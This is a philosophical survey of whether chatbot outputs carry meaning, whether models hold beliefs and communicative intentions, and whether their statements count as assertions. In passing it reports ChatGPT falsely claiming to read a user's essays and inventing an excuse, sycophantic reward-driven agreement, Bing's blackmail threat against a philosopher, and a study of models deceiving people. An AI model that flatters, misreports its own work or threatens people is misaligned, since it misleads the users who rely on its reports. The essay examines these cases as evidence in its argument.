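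Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend the view that at least some model outputs are meaningful by appealing to the idea that a word's meaning is its role in reasoning. The word "and" is a favourable case for them. Anyone who understands "and" will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and will infer each of A and B from "A and B". A model can follow this pattern without having seen anything in the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an AND gate, an electronic component, follows it too. The gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, but these values may stand for high and low voltage or for bright and dim lamps. The pattern amounts to the meaning of "and" only if A and B can be true or false, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye have already argued that a model's sentences cannot be.

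That reply assumes its own conclusion. Someone who thinks a model's sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true will see no difficulty in joining it with "and" to a sentence about Paris. But the reply does show that roles in reasoning could not give a model's words meaning if nothing else in its output had meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject Lederman and Mahowald's comparison of models to photocopiers. They accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because Carson's intentions gave the text its meaning and the machine preserved it. To show that models are different, they imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would have the same internal numbers and produce the same outputs, so models cannot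 be responding to meaning. But a photocopier would also make the same marks from a page of English\*, and the copy would mean whatever the page meant, so a machine can evidently pass on meaning without responding to it.

### A poem in the sand

Literary critics were arguing about text without intentions decades before chatbots. In "Against Theory" (1982), Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels claimed that "the meaning of a text is simply identical to the author's intended meaning" (quoted in Katz 2023, *Presence in Language Learning Models*). In their best-known example, a walker finds a stanza of a Wordsworth poem written in the sand. A wave washes up and, as it withdraws, leaves the second stanza below the first. The walker can suppose that some agent wrote them, perhaps Wordsworth's ghost or a living sea, or can put the marks down to erosion. If the marks come from erosion, Knapp and Michaels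 said, they "merely seem to resemble words".

Knapp and Michaels applied this to computers. They wrote that there is "no such thing as intentionless language", so whether computers can speak depends entirely on whether they can have intentions. *Against Theory, now with bots!* defends them against two legal scholars, Ronald Collins and David Skover, who want American free speech law to protect the output of programs such as Apple's assistant Siri. Collins and Skover hold that such output needs no intention because the recipient supplies the meaning. The essay replies that readers can mistake an accident for a message, or a message for an accident, without changing what it is. The critic Toril Moi has objected that a walker who recognises the poem has already seen words, and could only turn them back into mere marks by "a willed forgetting". This describes the experience well, but seeing words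 in the marks doesn't make them words, just as seeing a dog in a cloud doesn't put a dog there.

Unlike Knapp and Michaels, the computer scientist Jerry Hobbs had the intuition that the marks in the sand were words. In *Against Confusion*, Hobbs (1988) admitted that neither intuition was worth much, because the example is so implausible and everyone's reaction to it depends on their theory, so he looked for ordinary examples. The *New York Times* once reported that the Pioneer 10 spacecraft was carrying a message "in the form of a plague", where the writer had intended "plaque". Readers laugh at the misprint because they understand what it means, even though nobody meant it.

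Hobbs also typed 1129.35 − 959.47 into a pocket calculator, which displayed 169.88. Neither the designer nor the manufacturer had considered that subtraction, and Hobbs did not want to credit a calculator with intentions. Yet he could copy the number onto his tax return and become legally responsible for it. This shows that a text can be meaningful even if no one intended to produce that particular text. But the calculator's designer did intend its digits to stand for numbers and its minus key to subtract, so a defender of Knapp and Michaels can trace the meaning back to those intentions. This answer is harder to give for a chatbot, because no designer assigned meanings to its words.

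Language models revived the old dispute. In June 2023 *Critical Inquiry*, the journal that had published "Against Theory", held an online forum, *Again Theory* (2023), on language and intention "in the time of stochastic parrots". Katz, commenting on the forum, notes that for Knapp and Michaels a text produced by ChatGPT is not really a text. Underwood's contribution, *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* (2023), drew nearly the opposite lesson. Twentieth-century theorists such as Michel Foucault and Roland Barthes treated meaning as a product of a whole system of language, and Underwood thinks the success of models built by imitating large collections of writing tends to support them. He adds that Knapp and Michaels are not natural allies of the "stochastic parrots" paper. The paper holds that words need an intention to ground their meaning, whereas Knapp and Michaels say that meaning and intention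 are the same thing, so neither can ground the other.

The models' success is weaker evidence than Underwood suggests, since Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the outputs are fluent and useful but explain this by what readers bring to them. Language models do, however, raise a possibility that the beach story leaves out. Knapp and Michaels gave the walker a choice between an agent with intentions and a natural accident. A chatbot's answer might be neither, because, unlike the sea's marks, it depends on what English speakers have written. Stone and Stojnić agree with Knapp and Michaels that the wave makes no words, but disagree with them about chatbots.

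### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić's main evidence comes from people who say something other than what they intended. A tennis player means to say "racket" but says "bat". If her intention determined the word, she would have said "racket" with extraordinarily bad pronunciation. A quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". The contestant loses the point, even if everybody can tell it was a slip. The answer was false, so it had a meaning, and "rats" did not mean cats in it.

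Suppose Dr. X, from the stopped-watch example, writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to remind a child about school but sends it by mistake to the nurse, who tests a patient at four. The nurse was wrong about what the doctor meant, but Stone and Stojnić say it would be bizarre to add that the nurse only imagined that the message had a meaning.

The slips are a serious problem for Kaplan's claim that a speaker produces whichever word he intends, but less of a problem for a weaker requirement. Knapp and Michaels asked for very little when they wrote that we know "the speaker intends to speak", and everyone who makes a slip meets that condition. The quiz contestant intended to speak English and to answer a question, and Dr. X wrote the message for somebody to read. These cases show that words can keep their public meanings when an intention goes wrong, but all of them involve speakers who have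 intentions. To extend their argument to chatbots, Stone and Stojnić need an account of what makes something a word.

In psychologists' models of how people speak, a speaker starts with an idea, which activates an entry in the mental lexicon, the store of words in the speaker's mind. Activation spreads to related entries, so the idea of a dog also activates "cat", "bark" and "bone". The most active entry is selected and determines the grammar and sounds that follow. When a related entry is selected instead of the intended one, the speaker says "bat" for "racket". Other errors happen later, as when the speaker puts the right sounds in the wrong places and says "fig beet" for "big feet".

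On Stone and Stojnić's account, the word a person utters is the one whose entry won out over competing entries, whether or not the person intended it. Two speakers use the same word if their entries go back, through chains of earlier speakers, to the same coining. The "racket" used in tennis and the "racket" that means noise are different words, because the first goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand and the second began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. Likewise, the name of Kripke's aardvark, "Napoleon", is a new word that happens to be spelled like the emperor's name, so "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" cannot be about both of them.

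This account explains Sita's mistake differently. She selected the word for the animal, so her sentence was false whatever her listeners thought. Her case therefore supports neither side. The two sides disagree only when a speaker selects a word she didn't intend, and there the slips favour Stone and Stojnić.

The two accounts are also closer than their conclusions suggest. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only *implicit* intentions, which they describe as connections between a speaker's internal representations and her behaviour. Speakers don't have to think about conventions, which small children could not do. Sita implicitly intends to talk about the animal in the sense that her concept of the animal, not her concept of the equipment, led her to say "bat". Stone and Stojnić also look for an internal item that explains the word. The accounts disagree about whether that item must belong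 to a concept of bats or need only belong to a word with the right history.

### Whether a transformer selects words

Stone and Stojnić believe that language models acquire words from text and select them mechanically, much as people do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the software splits text into units for efficiency, without regard to meaning. A frequent pair of letters such as "ea" may become a unit although it means nothing. They conclude that the model loses even the information about which units are meaningful.

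But people also have to find the words in what they hear. "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound exactly alike, so a listener has to work out where each word ends. Stone and Stojnić cite experiments suggesting that human learners and computer models both do this partly by tracking which sounds or pieces tend to occur together. Cutting up the text is therefore harmless if the model can recover the words.

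There is some evidence that models select words. Stone and Stojnić cite studies of BERT, an early transformer from Google, which found that its vectors distinguish different senses of a word. BERT was designed to fill gaps in existing text, not to write answers, so these studies are more direct evidence that a model can distinguish senses in the text it receives than that it selects among them when it writes. A transformer also has no separate store of words that a researcher could inspect, and Stone and Stojnić concede that identifying the selected item isn't straightforward. Their claim that models select words is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the studies they cite.

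They compare a chatbot with a chess program. The program doesn't intend to follow the rules, but its designers built it to act in accordance with them, so its outputs count as moves. They do not claim that a chatbot takes part in the conventions of English, which on the usual view would require intentions. The chess comparison answers the general argument about infinitely many languages fairly well. Someone could invent a game in which the same outputs meant something else, but nobody concludes from this that the program hasn't made a move in chess.

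### Whether the conversation can settle what a speaker would

The pronoun "she" is the same word whether it stands for Sita or Maya, so selecting the word doesn't settle who it refers to. Stone and Stojnić argue that linguistic rules determine the referent by ranking the people and things mentioned as a conversation proceeds, and that "she" refers to the highest-ranked female. Much of the ranking depends on how sentences connect. "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there" is easy to follow because the second sentence explains the first. If the second sentence is "He likes spinach", readers look for an explanation and can't find one.

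The connection between two clauses can affect what a pronoun refers to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz is reacting to what Phil did, but Stanley if the sentence is listing two things that happened to Stanley. An intentionalist could say that the connection is only a clue to what the speaker had in mind. Stone and Stojnić answer with an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find this odd and hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan. If charitable listeners were looking for the speaker's intention, they should easily choose Thatcher, who is female and has just been mentioned. Yet the sentence sounds like a mistake even after the speaker explains that "her" meant Thatcher. This suggests that a rule determines what the pronoun refers to, at least in sentences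 of this form.

The rule doesn't help with Phil and Stanley until something determines how the two halves of the sentence connect. Stone and Stojnić accept that the sentence is ambiguous. Each way of connecting the halves fixes who "him" is, but the words allow both. The red glasses example has the same problem. If the second sentence explains how Sita managed to see Maya, Sita is wearing them, and if it describes what Sita saw, Maya probably is. A human speaker normally has one of these readings in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is strongest here, because Stone and Stojnić have replaced the question of who the pronoun refers to with the question of how the parts connect, and their conventions do not always answer the second question.

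The rest of the conversation often settles what an ambiguous passage means. If a user has just explained that Sita sees badly without her red glasses and asked how she recognised Maya, an answer containing the two sentences is about Sita's glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that such context only helps readers guess an intention, and that without an intention there is nothing to guess. They apply this even to a chatbot that is asked whether any mammals can fly and answers, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." In their view, there is no fact about which kind of bat this means, and readers choose the animal because it makes the answer relevant and informative.

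That is hard to accept, because the question about mammals was among the causes of the answer, and a question about cricket would have led to a different sentence. This dependence exists before any reader interprets the output. Sita's case shows that a speaker's intention can override what the surroundings suggest, but the surroundings may still settle something when there is no intention to override them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves make an exception for "tall" when a model is "piggy-backing" on what the user wrote. If a parent asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old, the parent has supplied the comparison. Chatbots mostly produce text in response to users, so the exception covers many outputs. If a user's message can supply a comparison for "tall", it is hard to see why it could not also supply a referent for "she".

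Some ambiguities would remain. Suppose a user asks for any sentence and the chatbot produces "A bat is stuck in the window." The conversation favours neither kind of bat. The model's internal vector may lean slightly towards the animal, but that does not obviously amount to choosing it. If the user asks which kind it was, an ordinary speaker would usually have had one in mind already, but the chatbot's reply may be a new choice rather than a report of an earlier one. Hobbs described something similar in Japanese linked poetry, in which several poets take turns writing stanzas and a new stanza often changes the setting of the previous one, or even the sex of the person in it. The new stanza gives the earlier one a meaning that its author never intended.

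In Guinzburg's conversation, by contrast, "those pieces" and "them" had an obvious referent, because she had asked for help in choosing among her essays. Stone and Stojnić imagine a company that decides its chatbot lacks the intentions needed for pronouns and therefore makes it avoid them. ChatGPT's excuse for not mentioning Madonna or Instagram, "because I never saw them", would then have ended "because I never saw specific references like Madonna or Instagram", which would have misled Guinzburg just as much.

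## Whether models have beliefs and intentions for their words to express

A chatbot's sentence may have its ordinary meaning even if nobody intended anything by it. But Grice defined speaker meaning in terms of intentions, so if ChatGPT did not intend Guinzburg to believe that her essay was stunning, then on his account it meant nothing by telling her so. Praise from a human reviewer also usually expresses a belief, and people call a reviewer who lacks that belief insincere. Whether chatbots have beliefs and intentions depends partly on how chatbots work and partly on what these states are, which philosophers have long disagreed about.

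### What training rewards

Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, mainly because of how companies train them. A person who tells you that the pub is open wants to convey a particular proposition and could word it in many ways. But the reward model that scores a chatbot's replies during training works on strings of words. Nothing guarantees that it will consistently score strings that convey one proposition above strings that convey another, and it may just reward certain words. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that it is probably P. A sycophantic chatbot might start with "Yes" whatever the correct answer is, and so reply "Yes, it's Q" when the user has guessed wrong. The "Yes" makes no sense as agreement, but a reward model that gives high scores to agreeable words could still score the reply highly.

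Stone and Stojnić also argue that an intention is more than a goal. On theories like Michael Bratman's, someone who forms an intention makes a commitment that limits later choices. If you have decided to take the 9:15 train, you stop comparing trains and may miss a better one. Training pushes a chatbot towards whatever output scores best, and they see no clear sign that this involves committing to anything. The scores also reflect the combined preferences of hired raters, whereas a communicative intention concerns the beliefs of the person being addressed, such as Guinzburg.

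These arguments show that companies do not train chatbots to have communicative intentions, but they leave open the possibility that training produces such intentions anyway. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, yet it produced people who intend to do other things, such as catch trains. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a system that only has to predict the next word of a physics textbook may do better if it represents some physics. The argument about raters has the same weakness, since children learn to talk from their families and later use what they have learned to tell things to strangers. The argument about commitment is harder to answer without looking inside a model.

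### Whether a model can think about what its hearer thinks

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues that models can't have intentions about anyone's mental states because they lack a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to people and use them to explain behaviour. He takes no stand on whether models have intentions at all.

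His argument starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causes. Church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, show that a day's chance of rain was 71% higher when the church there had held prayers for rain during the month before. The economists who studied the records think drought explains this, because a long dry spell in that region tends to lead to rain and also leads people to pray. Prayer is therefore evidence of coming rain but doesn't cause it. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) is higher than P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) is not, where "do" means that someone intervenes to make the prayer happen. The statistics alone are also consistent with prayer causing rain. Pearl concludes that no system can learn causes from such statistics unless it starts with some causal assumptions, and that standard language models start with none.

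Tiehen adds that a theory of mind is a theory about causes, with rules such as "fear causes flight", so a system that can't understand causes can't have one. He also assumes that speech acts require communicative intentions, which are about the hearer's mental states. It follows that a model can utter "It is raining" but can't assert it. He imagines a church in Murcia that uses a chatbot to handle prayer requests. The chatbot could produce "Please God, make it rain" at the right moments, but on his view it would not be praying.

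However, language models do well on psychologists' tests of theory of mind. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket understands that Sally has a false belief. GPT-4 passed a version about a file in a shared folder. Winnie Street and colleagues asked questions with up to six layers of mental states, such as "I know that you believe that I want...". On the six-layer questions, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and people were right 82% of the time.

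Tiehen replies that people have to infer mental states because they can't see them, but the words for mental states appear directly in the training text. A model can therefore learn which words go with "believes" without any theory of what beliefs cause. He also thinks a system with a theory of mind would use it all the time, lying, threatening and pleading to get what it wanted. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened to blackmail and ruin the philosopher Seth Lazar, but it didn't act on the threat.

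The least convincing step concerns what models can learn from. Pearl's result applies to a learner that only observes. Training text also contains people's statements about causes, possibly including the economists' explanation of the Murcia records, though Tiehen could say that a model learns only how the word "cause" goes with other words. In later training, the model's own outputs affect the scores it receives, which is more like praying and seeing whether it rains than like reading the records. There is also evidence that models track more than visible words. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2024 experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from a process with hidden states. The networks came to represent how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. This goes beyond associations among the words on the page, though it is a long way from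 a theory of mind and may not amount to understanding causes.

Tiehen's point about behaviour is fair, but it makes his conclusion depend on how systems behave. He says regular lying or blackmail in pursuit of goals would be much better evidence of a theory of mind than test scores. His examples of systems that fell short date from 2023. He grants that a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues is relevant, since at face value it shows models trying to deceive people.

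### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

*Interpretationism*, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended, is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if they are the best explanation of its behaviour. If a woman crosses the road and tries the door of a bakery, she probably wants bread and believes the bakery is open, because this makes sense of what she did. If the rest of her behaviour fits too, interpretationists think she has that desire and belief, whatever is going on inside her head.

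A simple version of this view would imply that a thermometer has beliefs. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Dennett avoids this by requiring that an explanation in terms of beliefs be better than one that treats the system as a physical object or an artefact. We don't need beliefs to explain a thermometer, but an engineering explanation of a chatbot's answer would involve billions of numbers, so "it thinks the file is in the other folder" may be the only explanation that anyone can use. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that, on all viable interpretationist theories, language agents (systems that use a language model to plan and act) have beliefs and desires.

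Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, because small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. If a chatbot gives opposite answers to two wordings of the same question, it is hard to say that it believes either. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so one agent might want only to win at chess and have no interest in poetry. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the answers. The model would then often say things it doesn't believe, and its inconsistency would be a sign of lying.

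This gives an interpreter a lot of freedom. When ChatGPT told Guinzburg that it was reading every word, perhaps it wanted to please her and knew that it wasn't reading. Perhaps it wanted to help and wrongly believed that it was. Or perhaps it had no view about whether it was reading and produced what an assistant would normally say. The conversation is consistent with all three explanations. With a human assistant, other behaviour, such as hurriedly opening the essays after she asked, would usually show which one was right.

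Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires, so lacking a body does not rule them out. They also mention experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more after playing the other role. They find such results suggestive but not decisive.

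### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from what anyone can observe rather than from a theory of belief. When asked for the capital of Spain, Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, answers "Madrid is the capital of Spain." They take this to show that it understood the question and answered it. Something that answers questions correctly normally knows the answers. Answering is also an action, and actions normally come with intentions, and intentions with goals. They conclude from such connections that chatbots are "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents" that assert things, make plans and have desires. They call this the *whole hog thesis*.

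Each step is supposed to be good evidence for the next, not proof. Cappelen and Dever accept that something could in principle answer questions without having a mind, but they don't think philosophers' stories about mindless talkers undermine the evidence. If you see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, the bare possibility that he is innocent is no reason to doubt his guilt. They also reject the inference from "it predicts text" to "it *only* predicts text", just as a van Gogh painting is pigment suspended in oil but is also a work of art. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes the related point that people can attribute mental states to animals without assuming that these states work just as ours do.

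The comparison with Jones relies on experience that people lack with chatbots. People know how someone usually comes to be holding a knife over a corpse, but they have no similar record of programs that seemed to have beliefs and were later shown by an independent test to have them. Cappelen and Dever rely on people's skill at detecting minds, but this skill developed among people and animals, and it can go wrong with machines. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA used simple pattern matching to turn users' remarks into questions. According to Stone and Stojnić, he reported that users felt as though they were talking with a sympathetic listener.

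Guinzburg's mistake is awkward for the same reason. ChatGPT's fluent and relevant answers led her to believe, for a while, that it was reading her essays, and Cappelen and Dever infer beliefs and intentions from much the same kind of evidence. They rightly warn that errors don't prove there is no mind, since children make things up too, but that warning doesn't address this case because the error was Guinzburg's.

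They also discuss someone who agrees that Claude answers questions but denies that it knows anything. If correct answers aren't evidence of knowledge, they argue, Claude's success looks like an unexplained fluke, and nobody can tell when to rely on it. But the success can be explained without assuming that Claude knows anything. The statement that Madrid is the capital of Spain appears many times in the training text, and training adjusted the model to continue text accordingly. This explanation also suggests being careful on subjects that the text rarely covers. Someone who accepts it could still say that it describes *how* Claude knows, so the disagreement still depends on what knowledge and belief require.

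### What "quasi-belief" leaves open

David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes chatbots as having *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*. A system quasi-believes that *p* if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes *p*. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this is the interpretationist's definition of belief, but that Chalmers uses it to introduce a new term, not to say what belief is. If an agent quasi-believes that a file is missing, one can expect it to search for the file or create a new one. Whether it also *really* believes this remains open. The prefix doesn't mean "fake", since people also quasi-believe most of what they believe.

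Chalmers admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, has them about the shape of the flat. Congdon objects that chatbots' quasi-beliefs are also unstable, because a single instruction to play a villain can reverse them. He prefers to say that models "predict" and "steer". Chalmers holds that a core of consistent behaviour is enough for quasi-belief, and a chatbot playing a villain will usually still say that Madrid is in Spain. Human actors also say different things in different roles.

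DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism ascribes too much, because words such as "want" and "know" imply a psychology that belongs to living things. An explanation in these terms can make sense of behaviour and still be false. For example, one could explain what a robot vacuum cleaner does by saying that it wants to clean the flat, though it wants nothing. Dennett's requirement handles this example fairly well, because a vacuum cleaner has a simple engineering explanation. It is less clear what an interpretationist should say if engineers one day find a simple explanation of a chatbot.

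DeVita thinks that quasi-beliefs are an overcorrection, because they describe only behaviour and so could miss complex internal states that models do have. DeVita instead proposes diagrams that lead from a query through the system's store of information to an output. The diagram for a belief-like state adds a number between 0 and 1 for certainty. The diagrams avoid psychological words, but they do not separate what a model represents as true from what a user would like to read, a distinction that matters in Guinzburg's case.

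Chalmers's term also doesn't settle whether chatbots have speaker meaning. If a chatbot behaves as though it wants Guinzburg to believe something, and to believe it because she recognises that the chatbot wants her to, then it has a quasi-communicative intention. But Grice required an intention, and a quasi-intention is certain to be an intention only if interpretationism is true.

### Looking inside the model

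*Representationalists*, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and helps produce behaviour in the right way. On this view, evidence that a model has beliefs has to come partly from inside the model. As a model processes a text, it computes temporary numbers called *activations*. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small separate program, to predict some fact from the activations alone.

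Goldstein and Levinstein give particular weight to a 2023 study by Li and colleagues, who trained a transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the rules or the board. Using probes on the network's activations, the researchers could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so they also edited the activations to represent a different position. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even for positions that no legal game could reach. Later analysis suggested that the network chooses moves using many narrow rules, but the editing shows that it uses some representation of the board.

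A model can represent something without believing it. In a passage that DeVita quotes, Chalmers notes that a model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be a goal, a belief or only a supposition. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a common-sense test in which researchers list what beliefs, desires and intentions each typically do, then classify an internal state by which list it fits. The paper expresses doubt that researchers can successfully apply this test with current tools in the standard cases.

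One function of beliefs is to distinguish what is true from what is false. In 2023 Burns and colleagues, and separately Azaria and Mitchell, argued that language models make this distinction internally. In 2024 Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that these studies were flawed. A probe for truth can easily succeed for the wrong reason. For example, if the true sentences in a test are mostly familiar and the false ones mostly strange, the probe may have learned to detect familiarity. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest the stricter criterion that a model should systematically mark sentences as true or false *and* use the marks to determine what it writes. They consider it unsettled whether models do this.

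There is better evidence of planning. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku turned particular inputs into outputs. When it composed verse, the activations for a rhyming word appeared before the model wrote the line leading up to that word. Although the model produces text one piece at a time, it had in effect chosen an ending and then written towards it. This is at least a small commitment of the kind that Stone and Stojnić could not find in how chatbots choose text.

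In 2026 Karvonen and colleagues described language models they had trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These "activation oracles" could detect, for example, bad tendencies that further training had introduced. The oracles may let researchers find representations that nobody had thought to probe for, though an oracle's answer is itself an output that someone has to check.

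Asking a chatbot about its own states is easier but less reliable. ChatGPT's explanation that it had tried and failed to open an essay read like a report of its own past, but was probably invented. The training text is full of people describing their thoughts, so a model can produce such descriptions whether or not they match anything inside it. These descriptions would be better evidence of the model's states if they changed to match when researchers edited the relevant activations.

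### Evidence for communicative intentions

Even a reliable probe for truth would show only that a model believes Madrid is the capital of Spain, not that it wants a user to believe it. The plan that Lindsey and colleagues found is closer to an intention, but it was a plan to produce a word, whereas Grice's speaker intends to change what a listener thinks.

Evidence of a communicative intention would have to involve the hearer. Suppose researchers found the activations that represent whether a user knows the date of the Battle of Waterloo. If they edited these from "doesn't know" to "knows" and the model then stopped explaining the date, its answer would depend on its representation of what the user knows. Passing the Sally test doesn't show this, because a model can answer questions about Sally without adjusting what it tells an actual user. Stone and Stojnić cite studies suggesting that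 models' apparent grasp of mental states may rest on shallow cues, and that tracking mental states in natural conversation is especially difficult.

Grice's further condition, that the hearer should recognise the speaker's intention, would be harder to test. The man who leaves a handkerchief at a murder scene wants to influence the detective without the detective noticing. An experimenter could test whether a model makes a similar distinction between telling a user about a problem and arranging for the user to stumble on it. If the model represented these as different ways of producing the same belief, and chose telling when it mattered that the user knew where the information came from, that would be good evidence that it has the intentions Grice described.

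Agents that work on a task over many steps provide more evidence than ordinary chatbots do. Coding agents break a large goal into smaller ones, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is natural to describe this in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, but they raise several doubts. One is that an agent's goals come from the user's prompt, but this does not seem important, since an employee who follows instructions still intends to do the work. Another is that current agents forget everything between sessions, but an agent that lost all its memory at the end of the day could still have an intention for an afternoon. A more serious doubt is that training, the company's instructions and the user's request all shape an agent's behaviour without any clear order of priority, so it may be impossible to say which goal explains what the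 agent did.

Stone and Stojnić think that newer systems make communicative intentions harder to attribute. Search results and written-out reasoning constrain the output, but in their view the same reward model still determines what the system prefers, and these additions make its choices harder to understand. They underestimate what some messages do within a longer task. Suppose an agent repairing a website needs a password. It asks the user for it, explains the request again when the user sends the wrong one, and returns to work once it has the right one. The request helps with the repair only if the user understands it, and the agent keeps trying until the user does. An interpretationist has a strong case for saying that the agent intends to be understood, though a representationalist would still want to find the intention inside the model.

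Guinzburg's conversation gives an interpreter less evidence for attributing beliefs and intentions to the model. When she first doubted that ChatGPT was reading her essays, its reply contained a firm claim that it was, but a later reply retracted this after she objected again. A plan to convince her therefore explains only part of what ChatGPT wrote.

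## Whether a model's statements are assertions

ChatGPT's reply "I am actually reading them—every word" has the grammar of a claim, and a later reply took it back. If a human assistant had written both, the first would have been an assertion and the second a retraction. Whether ChatGPT's replies count as either depends on what assertion is, which philosophers have not settled even for people.

### What asserting demands of a speaker

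On one old view, to assert something is to express a belief. Liars assert things they don't believe, so defenders of this view have to explain how they can express beliefs they lack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kent Bach and Robert Harnish held that the speaker intends the hearer to take the utterance as a reason to think the speaker has the belief. Max Black and Donald Davidson proposed more simply that the speaker represents herself as having it. But an actor who says "I'm in the biology department" on stage also represents himself, in some sense, as believing it, without asserting it.

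The main evidence for a link between assertion and belief is a puzzle that G. E. Moore noticed. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining" may well be true, since it often rains without people realising it, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. Moore argued that anyone who asserts that it is raining implies that she believes it, so she denies in the second half of the sentence what she implied in the first. If something like this is right, only a being that can have beliefs can assert anything.

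Stalnaker described assertion by its effect on the common ground, which he pictured as the set of all the ways the world could be if everything the parties take for granted is true. When one flatmate tells another that the dog is ill and the other accepts it, they rule out the possibilities in which the dog is well. Asserting what the common ground already includes is pointless, and asserting something incompatible with it is self-defeating, so a speaker has to keep track of what the others take for granted. But this description does not distinguish assertion from assuming something for the sake of argument, which can also add to the common ground.

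Much of the recent debate is about rules. In 1996 Timothy Williamson proposed that assertion has a single rule of its own: assert something only if you know it. An utterance is an assertion if the rule applies to it, whether or not the speaker obeys, so a lie still counts. Williamson pointed out that it seems wrong to tell someone "Your ticket did not win" merely because the lottery was a large one, however small the chance of a mistake. The knowledge rule explains this, because you don't know that the ticket lost. Other philosophers think that an assertion need only be true, or that the speaker need only believe it or have good grounds for believing it. The four rules disagree about whether the speaker may make the assertion in some simple cases:

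| Case | Knowledge rule | Truth rule | Justification rule | Belief rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You report the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| You say you have a cat at home, unaware that thieves have just taken it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stella, a creationist teacher, tells her class that humans evolved, because she knows the evidence supports it | No | Yes | Yes | No |
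| You have a hunch and state it as fact, and it happens to be right | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Many philosophers judge that the first three speakers did nothing wrong and that the fourth did, as the justification rule predicts. The first experiments with ordinary speakers seemed to count against this rule. John Turri told participants about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, and asked whether she should tell a guest that she has one. Most said no, although she had reason to think it was true. Later researchers noticed that Maria knew her inventory was sometimes mistaken, and that participants could take "should" to mean what would serve her purposes rather than what the rules allow. When they changed the story and the question, most participants gave answers that fit the justification rule.

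Which rule governs assertion matters for chatbots, because only a speaker with beliefs can obey the knowledge rule or the belief rule. A speaker can obey the justification rule while believing the opposite of what she says, as Stella, the creationist teacher in Jennifer Lackey's example, does when she teaches evolution. But this rule still assumes a speaker for whom believing the claim would be reasonable.

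Another group of theories concerns what happens after an assertion. Charles Sanders Peirce held that people who assert something make themselves liable to penalties if it is false. Robert Brandom emphasised that they must defend the claim if someone reasonably challenges it, and let others rely on whatever follows from it. If a colleague tells you that the pub is open, you may tell your friends, and if they doubt it you can refer them to your colleague. These theories depend less on what is in the speaker's mind, but they require a speaker whom others can hold to account.

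### The case that chatbots assert

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give three reasons to take seriously the idea that some of current chatbots' outputs are assertions. They do not regard these reasons as proof.

The first concerns what the outputs are for. A model trained only to predict text may have no function beyond producing probable sentences. When a company trains it further to give correct answers, its outputs can acquire the function of informing people. People also use chatbots partly because the answers are true often enough, which helps explain why companies keep running them. Several theories hold that assertions aim at truth or have the function of producing true beliefs, and these outputs seem to qualify. But the function can vary between outputs. If training rewarded flattery as well as accuracy, the praise Guinzburg received may have had the function of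 pleasing her, even though the same chatbot's answers about dates or capital cities have the function of informing.

Chatbots also appear to ask questions, give warnings, quote other people and write fiction. A false sentence is a problem in an answer about history, but not in a short story that the user asked for. Williams and Bayne point out that researchers who complain about hallucinations already assume that only some outputs present things as facts.

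Finally, chatbots, unlike thermometers and recorded messages, behave rather like people who assert things. They give reasons when asked, mostly avoid contradicting themselves in the next sentence, and often withdraw a claim when a user shows that it is wrong.

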